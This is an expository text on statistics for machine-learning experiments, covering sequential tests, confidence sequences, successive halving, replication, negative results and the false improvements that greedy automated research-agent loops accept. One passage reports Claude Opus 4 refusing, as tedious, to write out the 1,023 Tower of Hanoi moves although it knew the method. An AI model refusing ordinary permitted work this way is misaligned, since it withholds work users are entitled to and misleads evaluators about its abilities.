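Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that allows a look after every observation. He had worked on it for the American war effort, and it first appeared in a restricted report in 1943. The researcher chooses two hypotheses, here a gain of zero and a gain of 6 points. After each new pair of runs she computes the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the gaps so far would be if the gain were 6, divided by how probable they would be if it were zero. With α for the false positive rate and 1 − β for the power, she

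- accepts the change if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- drops it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise trains another pair.

For a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the limits are 16 and 0.21. The gap between two runs has a standard error of 4.2 points in the running example, and the ratio then has a simple form. She subtracts 3 (half of the six-point gain) from each gap and keeps a running total, and the ratio is e raised to a third of that total. She therefore accepts the change when the total reaches 8.3 and drops it when the total falls to −4.7. Here is how that might go, with invented gaps:

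| Pair | Gap | Gap minus 3 | Running total | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | Continue |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 10 | Continue |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 5.3 | Continue |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 55 | Accept |

The total moves in large steps and usually overshoots the limit, so the real error rates are lower than she asked for, with roughly 2% false positives and 91% power. The test takes about 3.4 pairs on average if the gain is 6 points and 2.5 if it is zero. A test of fixed size with the same error rates would need five or six pairs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when either hypothesis is true.

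The test's weak point in machine learning is that it relies on an assumed SD. If she assumes 3 and the true SD is 4.5, the total varies more than the limits allow for, and the false positive rate rises from about 2% to about 13%. An SD estimated from five runs could easily be that far off. The test is also unreliable when the true effect lies between the two effect sizes it compares. If the true gain is 3 points, the test takes a little over four pairs on average, and she accepts the change about 40% of the time.

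When answering or grading questions takes longer than training, the experimenter can use a simpler rule. *Simple Sequential A/B Testing* (Miller, 2015) describes it for comparing successes from two groups of website visitors. The experimenter picks a maximum total number of successes, N, stops as soon as the new version leads by 2√N successes, and declares no winner if the total reaches N first. If the versions are equally good, each success is equally likely to come from either, so the lead behaves like heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. Unlike Wald's test, the rule doesn't need a second hypothesis.

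The rule also works for the disagreements in a paired comparison, which are like coin tosses if the two models are equally good. With N = 64, the researcher asks new questions until the new version has won 16 more disagreements than it has lost, or until there have been 64 disagreements. The false positive rate is just under 5%, and the test has about 83% power if the new version really wins two-thirds of the disagreements, as it did in the running example. She should start the count from zero. The result would still apply only to these two trained models.

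Miller's rule is slower than a fixed test when there is no effect. In his tables, it saves the most observations when the effect is larger than planned. In one case with a small expected improvement, it needed 17% fewer observations than the fixed test if the improvement was as expected, and 53% fewer if the improvement was twice as large.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look at the results, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The experimenter can check it after every pair of runs and stop for any reason, even because the compute has run out or the result looks good.

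It relies on a property of likelihood ratios. If a change does nothing, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however long she continues. This remains true if she averages the ratio over a range of possible gains instead of picking one. The interval after n pairs contains every value that the averaged ratio has not yet ruled out. If the gaps follow a bell curve with SD σ, and she averages over a bell curve with SD τ, the interval extends this far to each side of the average gap:

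√[ 2σ²(σ² + nτ²)/(n²τ²) × ln( 20√(1 + nτ²/σ²) ) ]

She has to choose τ before she starts, and a typical size for a real gain is a sensible choice. A bad choice makes the intervals wider but not wrong. With σ at 4.2 and τ at 6 points:

| Pairs | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 8.3 points | ± 13.8 points |
| 4 | ± 4.2 points | ± 6.4 points |
| 10 | ± 2.6 points | ± 4.1 points |
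| 20 | ± 1.9 points | ± 3.0 points |

The four gaps in the earlier example of Wald's test have a mean of 6 points. Wald's test has already accepted the change, but the confidence sequence gives an interval of −0.4 to 12.4, which includes zero, so she would have to keep adding runs if she used it. The confidence sequence takes more runs because she commits to less in advance.

A Bayesian would object to all these corrections on the grounds that ten runs give the same evidence whether or not someone looked after the fifth. The earlier rule for building on a result, P > L/(G + L), is Bayesian in this sense, so an experimenter can update P after each pair and act as soon as it exceeds the threshold. In the example, the likelihood ratio of 55 raises a prior of 10% to 86%, and the number of looks doesn't affect the calculation. Miller (2010) recommends Bayesian designs for this reason. But the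 answer depends on the prior. Someone who starts at 50% when only 5% of her ideas work will accept many useless ones, and checking after every run gives her more chances to do so.

### Successive halving

A researcher who needs only the best of many variants can use successive halving. She gives every variant a small amount of compute, drops the worse half, doubles the compute for the rest, and repeats. With 16 variants, that could mean one run each, then two more for each of the best eight, four more for each of the best four, and eight more for each of the last two. Each round takes 16 runs, for a total of 64.

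Splitting 64 runs evenly among 16 recipes would give each one four. Suppose one recipe is 2 points better than the other 15, which are all equal, and the run-to-run SD is 3. Halving picks the best recipe a little under half the time, compared with 36% for an even split. If the best recipe is 5 points better, both methods pick it about 92% of the time.

Researchers often save more by shortening the training in early rounds, but this is risky if some methods start slowly. Hu and colleagues compared the standard optimizer AdamW with POET, which trains a model by rotating a fixed set of random weights. POET was far ahead after 0.6 billion tokens and still ahead after 2 billion, but AdamW was ahead after 6 billion and further ahead after 30 billion. Dropping the trailing method after 2 billion tokens would have eliminated AdamW, which did better with longer training.

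The winner still needs confirmation runs, because the contest produces a winner even if all 16 recipes are useless. The winner's score is also too high. If the recipes are equally good and each round ranks them only by that round's runs, the winner's average over all its 15 runs is still 0.9 points above its true score, which is more than the average's standard error of 0.8. Three or four new runs, on questions not used in the contest, give a fair score.

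### Whether a significant result will be significant again

Many people wrongly expect a result with a p-value of 0.05 to repeat 95% of the time. *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) cites a survey of 70 academic psychologists in which 60% made the same mistake about a p-value of 0.01.

Suppose the observed gain is exactly at the cutoff of 1.96 standard errors and the true gain is the same. An identical repeat is then equally likely to land above or below the cutoff, so the chance of a second significant result is one half. If both gains are instead a larger number of standard errors, z, that chance is the probability that a draw from a bell curve centered on z exceeds 1.96.

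| First p-value | Chance of a second significant result, if the true effect equals the observed one | Estimate from medical trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | under 30% |
| 0.01 | 73% | |
| 0.005 | 80% | about 50% |
| 0.001 | 91% | |

The last column comes from *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022), which used the results of more than 40,000 trials. Its figures are lower because of selection bias. The exact numbers apply only to medicine, but the same bias affects machine-learning experiments. A repeat that misses the cutoff often still has the correct sign. Van Zwet and Goodman estimate that a result with a p-value of 0.05 has the correct sign 93% of the time.

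Berrar estimated the chance of repeating a significant result when comparing two classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. If one wins on 29 of 44 datasets, the p-value is 0.049 and the estimated chance of another significant win is 57%. Since the true win rate is uncertain, that chance could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. He recommends a p-value threshold of about 0.003 for a 95% chance of repeating a result. That looks optimistic for comparisons like the running example, because the calculation behind the table gives only an 84% chance at 0.003 and reaches 95% only at about 0.0003.

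The repeat should therefore be larger than the original experiment. *Exact replication*, which discusses animal studies, compares a same-sized repeat of a barely significant result to a coin toss and calls for a separate power calculation. If the true effect equals the barely significant effect first observed, the repeat needs twice as many runs as the first experiment to reach 80% power. If the true effect is half as large, the repeat needs eight times as many.

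A failed repeat with low power is also weak evidence against an idea. If the researcher thinks a change is 40% likely to be real, and it fails a repeat that had 50% power, the probability falls only to about 25%.

### What a negative result still allows

She should hold negative results to the same standard before writing that an idea doesn't work. If each version in the running example had scored 70 on a single run, the interval for the gain, counting only variation between training runs, would reach 8 points, so she couldn't rule out the six-point gain she hoped for. With eight runs of each version and equal averages, the interval would reach 2.9 points. If a gain of less than 3 points isn't worth having, she could drop the idea with some confidence.

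Hu and colleagues report their negative results this way. They asked whether language models train better if the rows of their weight matrices have to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Their baseline controls only the length of each row. The version that came closest to the baseline required rows to be orthogonal within blocks of eight. They trained a 360-million-parameter model both ways with the same three seeds and took the difference in loss for each seed. The table gives the change in loss in thousandths, with negative numbers showing improvement.

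| Training tokens | Average change | 95% interval | Largest improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | +0.8 | −4.9 to +6.5 | 4.9 |
| 29 billion | +0.9 | −2.3 to +4.0 | 2.3 |
| 55 billion | +1.1 | −0.3 to +2.5 | 0.3 |

For the first row, the changes for the three seeds were about +2.1, −1.8 and +2.2. Their SD is 2.3, so their average has a standard error of 1.3. With three seeds, the interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side of the average.

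The average change is nearly the same in all three rows, but the evidence against a useful gain is much stronger in the last one. The baseline had beaten a well-tuned standard optimizer by 13 to 18 thousandths, so a further improvement of 4.9 would be worth having. At the rate the loss was falling, that would equal about 6% more training, while an improvement of 0.3 would equal less than 1%. Two more seeds in the first row, for a total of five, would have cut the largest possible improvement from 4.9 to about 2 if the average and SD had stayed the same.

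With blocks of 32 rows, the interval excluded any improvement at all three training lengths, so the constraint did harm there. A more flexible version gave less clear results. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it improved the loss by 1.0 on average, but the interval ran from an improvement of 2.3 to a worsening of 0.3. Hu and colleagues conclude that orthogonality "does not help", but for this version the evidence shows only that any gain is small.

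A single run gives an interval far too wide to rule out a useful gain, so when an idea fails a one-run screen, the researcher drops it only because it is probably useless. In the example with 20 ideas, failing the screen lowers the probability that an idea gives a real gain from 10% to under 3%, which is too low to justify more runs while better candidates still need them. In her log she should record the gain and its interval rather than "doesn't work", so that she or a colleague can return to the idea if runs later take less compute.

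## When each result becomes the next baseline

The calculations so far compare each new version with one fixed old version. But a researcher who accepts a change usually tests the next idea on top of it, so a false improvement becomes part of the baseline for every later comparison.

### A loop that keeps every higher score

Suppose a researcher starts from the old recipe, which scored 70, and tries one change after another, training once with each. If a change scores above the baseline, she keeps it and its score becomes the new baseline. Suppose also that none of the changes has any effect, so each score is a random draw around a true value of 70, with an SD of 3 points.

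Her first eight changes might score 68, 72, 70, 67, 71, 75, 69 and 73. She keeps the second and the sixth. She rejects the eighth, although it beat the original score by 3 points, because the baseline is now 75.

When she tests change number k, she already has k scores, counting the original one. If none of the changes has any effect, all k + 1 scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/(k + 1). Over 100 useless changes, she will therefore see 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2 apparent improvements on average. The final record is the highest of 101 noisy scores, and on average it is about 2.5 run-to-run SDs above the true score.

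| Useless changes tried | Apparent improvements | Average record, if the true score is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 74.8 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 77.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 79.7 |

Real improvements then often fail to beat the inflated record. A change that adds 6 points scores 76 on average, so it beats a record of 77.5 only 31% of the time, and a change that adds 3 points beats it only 7% of the time. The two changes would beat the true average of 70 in 98% and 84% of runs, respectively.

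Thomas's baseline run was unlucky, which made every change look better than it was. In a loop where each new best result becomes the next baseline, the baseline is usually lucky instead, so later changes look worse than they are.

If the researcher retrains the current version before every comparison, she no longer compares against a score inflated by past luck, but half of all useless changes now pass, along with some harmful ones. Suppose each of 20 changes really lowers the score by 1 point. About 8 of them will still appear to help, by an average of 3 points each. If she keeps those 8, she will log a total gain of about 25 points while making the recipe 8 points worse.

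### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, which automates this kind of loop. It gives an AI agent a 630-line program that trains a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes and checks its prediction error on validation data. According to Data Science Dojo's *karpathy autoresearch explained*, the agent commits any change that lowers the error, and that version becomes the new baseline.

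Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster.

Online critics suspected that many of the smaller gains were noise, because the last improvement in one published run came only from changing the random seed. Karpathy noted that two earlier finds, a warm-up period at the start of training and a particular seed, did not help when he tried them again.

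If all 700 changes had been useless, the loop would still have recorded about six improvements. It recorded 20, which is clearly more, and the result on the larger model is better evidence because it came from a different model. But that test measured all 20 changes together, so it can't show which of them work. More than six of the 20 could be false improvements, because each real gain brings the true score closer to the record and gives later useless changes another chance to pass.

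A long plateau is also hard to interpret. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run about 100 experiments on an image-recognition model over ten weeks, under the same rule of keeping any improvement. One early idea produced about 80% of the gain on a standard image test. Dozens of later ideas achieved little until the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and changed several other parts of its workflow. They call the rule greedy hill-climbing and think it was the main reason the agent tended to make small, safe changes. A lucky record score may also have prolonged the plateau, since the agent tested each idea only once.

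### Rerunning the doubtful gains

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, describe a team of AI agents with a stricter rule. The agents share a log of experiments and a "champion," the best version so far. Gao and colleagues use the term "champion pollution" for a false improvement that corrupts every later comparison. To prevent it, the agents compare the champion's score with that of each new version:

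- if the new version is more than 2 run-to-run SDs better, they accept it
- if it is between 0 and 2 SDs better, they run it again with a second seed and accept it only if that run also beats the champion
- if it is no better, they reject it.

If the champion's true score were known exactly, a useless change would pass on the first run 2.3% of the time. It would land in the middle band and be rerun 47.7% of the time, and half of those reruns would pass. The rule would therefore accept about 26% of useless changes (2.3% + 23.9%), compared with 50% for a rule that keeps any gain.

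In practice, the champion's score is noisy too. The table shows how often a useless change and one that truly improves the score by 6 points would pass if the run-to-run SD were 3.

| Champion's recorded score | Useless change, any gain | Useless change, AutoScientists | 6-point gain, any gain | 6-point gain, AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 50% | 26% | 98% | 97% |
| 3 points too high | 16% | 3% | 84% | 73% |
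| 3 points too low | 84% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| One ordinary run (average) | 50% | 34% | 92% | 88% |

False acceptances are most likely when the champion's score was low by chance. Only the new version is rerun, so its scores from both seeds are compared with the same low score.

Almost all the false acceptances come from the middle band, where a tiny gain on each of two runs is enough. Even if the agents never accepted a change on a single run, two gains in a row would let 25% of useless changes through. If the researcher knows the baseline well, she can use the same computing time better by rerunning only changes that gain at least 3 points, three times each, and accepting those whose new runs pass a 5% test. Both rules take about 1.5 runs per useless change.

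| | AutoScientists rule | One run, then three more |
|---|---|---|
| Useless changes accepted | 26% | 0.8% |
| Changes worth 6 points accepted | 97% | 81% |
| Changes worth 3 points accepted | 73% | 27% |
| Share of accepted changes that are real, if 10% of ideas are worth 6 points | 29% | 92% |

The AutoScientists rule is better at finding small gains, so it may suit a search if someone will check the results later, but it is too lenient otherwise.

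The agents also have to estimate the SD. They start with a cautious default, switch to an estimate based on the pairs of scores from their reruns once they have three pairs, and fix that estimate after five. With n pairs, the estimate is √[ Σ(first score − second score)² / (2n) ]. After five pairs, the true SD could still be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. But if the estimate were half the true value, the false acceptance rate would rise only from 26% to 33%.

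Gao and colleagues tested the system on the training program from autoresearch. They measured prediction error in bits per byte and estimated its run-to-run SD at about 0.0007. In 50 experiments, their agents cut the error from 0.998 to 0.9777, or about 29 SDs, so the improvement as a whole was not seed noise. A single agent running autoresearch reached 0.9790. The two scores differ by less than 2 SDs, and each is the best from one search, so this result alone doesn't show that the team of agents is better.

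The later gains were much smaller. Starting from 0.9777, the team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, a total gain of 6.7 SDs, or about one SD per improvement. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting champion. The total is still far more than useless changes would normally produce, so some of the improvements were probably real. The single agent accepted none of its 100 changes from the same starting point, where it had to beat the best of 50 noisy scores.

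### Retesting the winner with ten new seeds

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) let an agent search freely for better ways to train a small neural network to steer a spacecraft. After the search, they retrain only the leading candidates with new seeds. They accept a candidate only if its average beats the original baseline's by at least 2 run-to-run standard deviations and it meets the safety requirements on every seed.

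Both rules use 2 SDs, but this one is far stricter because it applies to averages. With ten runs of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.45 SDs, so a gain of 2 SDs is about 4.5 standard errors. Fewer than one useless candidate in a thousand would pass.

However, the rule misses modest improvements. With an SD of 3 points, a true gain of 6 points would pass half the time, and one of 3 points about 1% of the time. More runs would not help detect the 3-point gain, because the observed gain must still reach 6 points. The rule is therefore better for testing a complete recipe of many changes than for testing each change on its own.

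The complete recipes in this study passed easily. In the first task, a spacecraft had to reach a target, and the average miss fell from 4.04 to 0.10 meters, a drop of 15 SDs. In the second, it had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. Its error score fell from 8.45 to 0.38, a drop of 5.2 SDs, and all ten retrained models met the safety requirements.

The new seeds also changed which candidate won. In the docking task, a narrow network had the best single run, scoring 0.33, but averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so Jain and Linares chose it.

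### When the search learns the test

If every experiment in a loop reuses the same questions, the recipe can gradually adapt to them, even with new seeds.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this adaptive dependence. The usual corrections for multiple tests assume that the variants don't depend on the test questions, but in a loop, each new variant depends on how earlier ones scored on those questions.

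In an extreme example, a student submits 100 sets of random answers to a test with 100 yes-or-no questions. The best set will get about 62 right by luck. If she then flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50, and answers each question by majority vote among the 100 sets, she will get about 79 right. She still knows nothing about the subject and would get about 50 right on 100 new questions.

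Sun and colleagues describe two methods from 2015 for limiting how much information a search gets from each score. Dwork and colleagues used differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen noise so that answers reveal little about any single example. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the previous best.

The damage may be small in practice. Recht and colleagues (2019) found little overfitting of this kind on widely used image benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reuse often does less harm than worst-case theory predicts. One likely reason is that most researchers try ideas they expect to work on any images, rather than using their scores to work out the answers. An automated loop can make many more attempts, and some of its changes may have no rationale beyond the score, so the evidence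 from image benchmarks may not apply to it.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should use one measure to guide the search and separate, protected evidence to judge the final claim. It cites an analysis of MLE-bench, which compares agents with human results in data-science competitions. The agents submitted whichever solution had the best validation score. Submitting the solution with the best test score would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gap overstates the harm from overfitting, because picking the best test score in hindsight also benefits from luck on the test.

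### Correcting for every possible history

Sun and colleagues developed REUSE, a method that lets a loop test on the same questions many times. REUSE gives the search only its decision to accept or reject each change, never the score. The search can still use other data without restriction.

With one candidate per round, three rounds of accept-or-reject decisions can produce only 2³, or eight, histories. If the search program's random choices are held fixed, each history leads to one particular fourth candidate, whatever the test questions are. A correction that covers all eight candidates therefore covers the one the search reaches. If the search received exact scores from 0 to 100 instead, three rounds could produce about a million histories.

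In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, the total error allowed for each comparison is

α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹ ]

Here α is the chance of any false acceptance in the whole search, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways that p of the earlier rounds could have ended in an acceptance. REUSE uses part of this allowance for a paired test of the two versions and the rest for a lower bound on the total improvement so far.

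With α at 5%, one candidate per round, and an equal split between the test and the bound, the new version in the running example would fail in the first round. It won 12 of the 18 questions on which the two versions disagreed, and it would need to win at least 15. In round 100, after three acceptances, the cutoff is below one in a trillion, so even winning all 18 would not be enough.

The method is workable with larger tests because the gain it needs grows much more slowly than the cutoff shrinks. With 2,000 questions and 18% disagreement, the smallest gain it can reliably detect rises from about 3 points in the first round to about 7 points in round 100.

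Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules on the task of classifying forest types. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the search 30 times for each test size. They measured the true effect of each accepted change on 50,000 examples that the search never used, and counted an acceptance as false if the effect was zero or negative. The table shows the average final improvement in percentage points and the total number of false acceptances across the 30 searches.

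| Rule | Improvement, 2,000 examples | False acceptances | Improvement, 10,000 examples | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it scores higher | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 examples, 19% of the changes the simplest rule accepted were false acceptances, yet the rule ended with the same improvement as REUSE. Its final score overstated the true improvement by only 0.4 points. In this task, false acceptances mostly added useless changes and did little damage to the final result.

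The Bonferroni correction also had no false acceptances, although it doesn't account for adaptive dependence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the extra correction prevented any errors. REUSE did much better than Bonferroni on the smaller test, probably in part because it is more lenient in the first round, when large gains are easier to find.

The guarantee accounts only for the choice of test questions, so a useless change to a training recipe can still pass because of a lucky training seed.

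### When a noisy search still pays

Defenders of automated search reply that it is acceptable for most of its discoveries to be noise, as long as checking them takes few resources. Suppose an automated search finds ten apparent improvements overnight, but only one is real. As in the earlier examples, building on the real one gains 30 researcher-days, and building on a useless one wastes 15. Building on all ten would result in a net loss of 105 researcher-days.

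If the researcher first tests each change with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, she gains an average of 24 days from the real improvement and loses about 7 days to useless changes that pass. She comes out about 12 days ahead if each test takes half a day of her time, and about 13 days behind if each takes three days. She breaks even at 1.7 days per test.

Rechecking autoresearch's improvements would take relatively little compute. Retraining each of the 20 improvements with ten new seeds would take 200 five-minute runs, compared with 700 in the original search. A loop that trains for a week at a time would need a stricter rule for accepting changes from the beginning, because rechecking so many of them would take too much compute.

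### Checking a stack of changes

After accepting a change, the researcher should train the new version again with fresh seeds and use only those new scores as the baseline. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points, the average of three new runs has a standard error of 1.7 points. She should also use a stricter rule than "keep any gain," which accepts half of all useless changes even when the baseline is accurate.

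She should also compare the stack of accepted changes with the original version from time to time, using new seeds and questions not used in the search. This takes far fewer runs than testing each change. If ten changes add 1 point each, three runs of each version are enough to detect the total gain of 10 points, whereas detecting a single one-point change would take 143. If the stack shows no gain, she can return to the original version before building further.

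A stack that passes may still contain useless or harmful changes. To find them, she can remove one change at a time and retrain, as Jain and Linares did for both of their tasks. In the docking task, only more training examples and longer training mattered on their own, and a recipe with just those two changes still beat the baseline by about 5 SDs. The learning rate also seemed to matter at first, but that effect disappeared when they measured the noise with ten seeds.

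In the other task, four changes seemed to do nothing when the researchers removed them one at a time. When they removed all four together, the average miss rose from 0.10 to 0.19 meters, so they kept all four. The individual tests may have missed this partly because the researchers treated any difference below 0.13 meters, half of the original baseline's SD, as no effect, although the improved recipe varied by only 0.007 meters between seeds. Removing a change could double the error and still count as harmless. For these tests, she should use the SD of the recipe she is shortening, and she should retest the shortened recipe as a whole before making it the next baseline.

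## How researchers disagree about speed and rigor

Every confirmation run takes time that the researcher could spend on a new idea. Experienced researchers give different advice about this trade-off, partly because they have different projects in mind.

### Trying as many ideas as possible

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) lists what he looks for in people who run language-model experiments with him. He gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly (45% for speed of implementation and 25% for making things work), 20% to choosing a direction, 5% to clear communication, and 5% to everything else. Statistical care has no separate weight. His ideal collaborator discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked.

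Perez's reason is that many ideas sound sensible and nobody can tell which will work, so the first success may be the fifth idea or the twentieth. If each idea has a 10% chance of working, trying five gives a 41% chance of at least one success, and trying 20 gives 88%. To get through that many, he starts with the quickest version of each idea. He sends 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot, then adds examples to the prompt, then samples many answers and keeps the best. He fine-tunes later and uses reinforcement learning as a last resort. He advises keeping frequent runs under about 16 hours, so that one can run overnight and the next can start the following evening.

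A few messages are enough to find common behaviors but not rare ones. Ten messages will almost always reveal a behavior that occurs in 30% of a model's answers, but they have only about a 10% chance of revealing one that occurs in 1%.

Perez wants so many results that his collaborators have to choose the most important ones for the weekly meeting. If they choose by the size of the gain, many of the scores the supervisor sees will be inflated by luck. Collaborators can reduce this problem in a few seconds by saying how many ideas they tried.

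Recht argues in *metascience of pull requests* (2025) that nobody would have built anything in machine learning if the field had followed classical statistics. In *standard error of what now* (2025), he doubts that popular changes to the design of language models had a deep statistical basis. He also criticizes a conference checklist that asks for details about error bars but doesn't require authors to release their code.

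Nobody can test Recht's claim directly, but many teams tried those design changes in their own models, so a useless change had many chances to fail. Such repetition can take years to expose a mistake, as when newer designs seemed better than the LSTM until someone tuned all of them equally. It also works only if users notice the failures. A team will notice if a change makes its model train badly, but it may not learn for a long time that a safety test overstated how often the model refuses.

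### Which uncertainty to remove first

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with the tasks that give the most information per unit of time. In one of his examples, a project has two parts that must both succeed. One takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and the other takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the short part is done first and fails, the four hours are saved, which averages 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes. Starting with the long part saves an average of 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the short part should come first even though the long one is far more likely to fail.

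In general, she should start with the part with the largest (1 − p)/T, where p is its chance of success and T is the time it takes. Sorting by this ratio gives the best order for any number of independent parts, because swapping two neighbors that are out of order always saves time. Steinhardt thought that a project with many parts would require comparing every possible order. For failures that can appear partway through a task, he offers a second method, which ranks parts by −ln(p)/T. In this example, it slightly favors starting with the long part.

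Other researchers give simpler versions of this advice. Miranda (2026) teaches students to find the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first. Carlini (2026), in *How to win a best paper award*, starts with the sub-problem most likely to fail, and says he begins about five times as many papers as he finishes. Neither rule accounts for how long each test takes, which can change the order, as it does for the checks in this table, where the times and chances are invented.

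| Check on the six-point gain | Time | Chance that it ends the project | Chance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answers behind the gain | 15 minutes | 10% | 40% |
| Regrade the saved answers with a second judge | 1 hour | 15% | 15% |
| Train two more pairs of models | 8 hours | 50% | 6% |

She stops at the first failure, so the checks take 7.3 hours on average in this order and 8.6 hours in the reverse order. The difference is small, and she can read answers while the new models train.

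Steinhardt and Perez differ more about what to do after a failure. Steinhardt wants to know why an attempt failed, because one failed version of an idea is weak evidence about the others. Suppose an approach has a 40% chance of being sound, and a sound approach works in 20% of its possible implementations. One failure lowers the chance that the approach is sound only to 35%, and five failures lower it to 18%.

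A commenter on Perez's post argued that ruling out abstract ideas is hard, perhaps impossible, in deep learning, so researchers should try many distinct approaches instead. Perez broadly agreed, and added that language-model research has so many easy problems left that someone who gets stuck should usually switch to another. In the example, a second attempt at the same approach has about a 7% chance of working. If the researcher has new ideas that are more likely to work and take no longer to try, she should move on.

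### Mistakes that more seeds won't reveal

Chan most often advises junior collaborators to do quick sanity checks. Several of his examples involve mistakes that would have affected every run. He has seen many experiments with AI agents where the software connecting the model to its tools was broken, or the model didn't understand how to use it. Counting the tool calls and how many succeeded would have revealed the problem. He has also worked on research where someone had accidentally left a model's reasoning turned off, which checking the length of the reasoning would have revealed.

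Another of his examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With ten disks, the solution takes 1,023 moves. When Chan asked Claude Opus 4 to write them all out, it called the task tedious and refused, although its answer showed that it had the right method. A researcher who saw only a score of zero might conclude that the model couldn't solve the puzzle, and running more seeds would probably produce more zeros.

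In the running example, the researcher should start with the 12 questions that the new version passed and the old version failed. If a grading mistake in the new version's favor explains the whole gain, at least six of those passes must be wrong, so she can test that explanation by reading the 12 answers. She should also read the six answers on which the new version did worse, because a grading mistake can also hide a gain. Researchers who look for bugs only after disappointing results bias their scores upward, because they fix only the errors that lower them.

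Reading answers can't replace repeating the training with new seeds, though, because the answers from a lucky run look normal. Chan also warns against letting a five-minute check grow into three hours of building software to classify every answer.

### How long to believe something unproven

*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) recommends a different standard of evidence for each stage of a project. While exploring, researchers should gather information quickly. Nanda doesn't mind if they believe something false for a while, as long as they keep trying to disprove it. Once they have a specific hypothesis to test, he wants more quantitative evidence, and if they have to rely on individual examples, they should pick them at random. Publication requires still more evidence, because readers are more skeptical and haven't seen everything the researcher has.

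In the earlier calculation, a one-day repeat was worthwhile if a false result would waste more than about six days, which suggests how long "a while" can be. Kirouane and Petrocheilos held their false belief about the training data for several weeks.

Nanda estimates, from his impression as a reader rather than a count, that at least half of papers are nearly useless because their authors weren't skeptical enough. He says he often dismisses a paper because it didn't test some simple, boring explanation for its results, and more runs of the same experiment wouldn't fix that. In a related complaint, a position paper by Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argues that most machine-learning experiments are exploratory, although researchers present them as confirming a hypothesis. Researchers can then publish a result that hasn't gone through Nanda's testing stage.

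A prediction can be wrong even when an experiment seems to confirm it. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda describes how, before he had the main experimental results, he predicted which algorithm a small neural network would use. The results seemed to confirm his prediction and he felt very confident, but researchers later found that the network was doing something else.

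### Collecting data until p is below .001

Bogdan, a psychologist who also studies the inner workings of language models, thinks researchers in that field shouldn't settle for a p-value between .01 and .05. Data there are usually easy to collect, so he thinks they should gather more until p is below .001. He cites a study of attempts to repeat published findings, in which 74% of findings with an original p-value of .005 or less held up, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05.

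The data, from *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), cover 103 published findings in the social and behavioral sciences. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a replication rate of around 50% in large replication projects, and suggests low power, unlikely hypotheses and questionable research practices as possible reasons. These problems also occur in machine learning, but not necessarily to the same degree. The figures may even be out of date for psychology. Bogdan's survey of 240,355 articles, *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), found that the typical study now reports much smaller p-values than in 2004.

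The pattern should still apply, because it follows from how p-values work. An experiment with 80% power gives a p-value between .01 and .05 about 21% of the time if the effect is real, and 4% of the time if it isn't. Such a result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by about 5. A p-value below .001 multiplies them by about 310.

| Prior | After p between .01 and .05 | After p below .001 |
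|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 97% |
| 50% | 84% | 99.7% |

A p-value of .02 is therefore weak evidence for an effect the researcher thought unlikely, but fairly good evidence for one she already had reason to expect. The table assumes that she ran one test and reported it whatever the result.

Collecting data until the p-value is small enough normally produces too many false positives, but Bogdan's cutoff is strict enough to limit them. If a researcher checks the p-value 100 times, the false positive rate is about 1.5% with Bogdan's cutoff, compared with 37% with a cutoff of .05.

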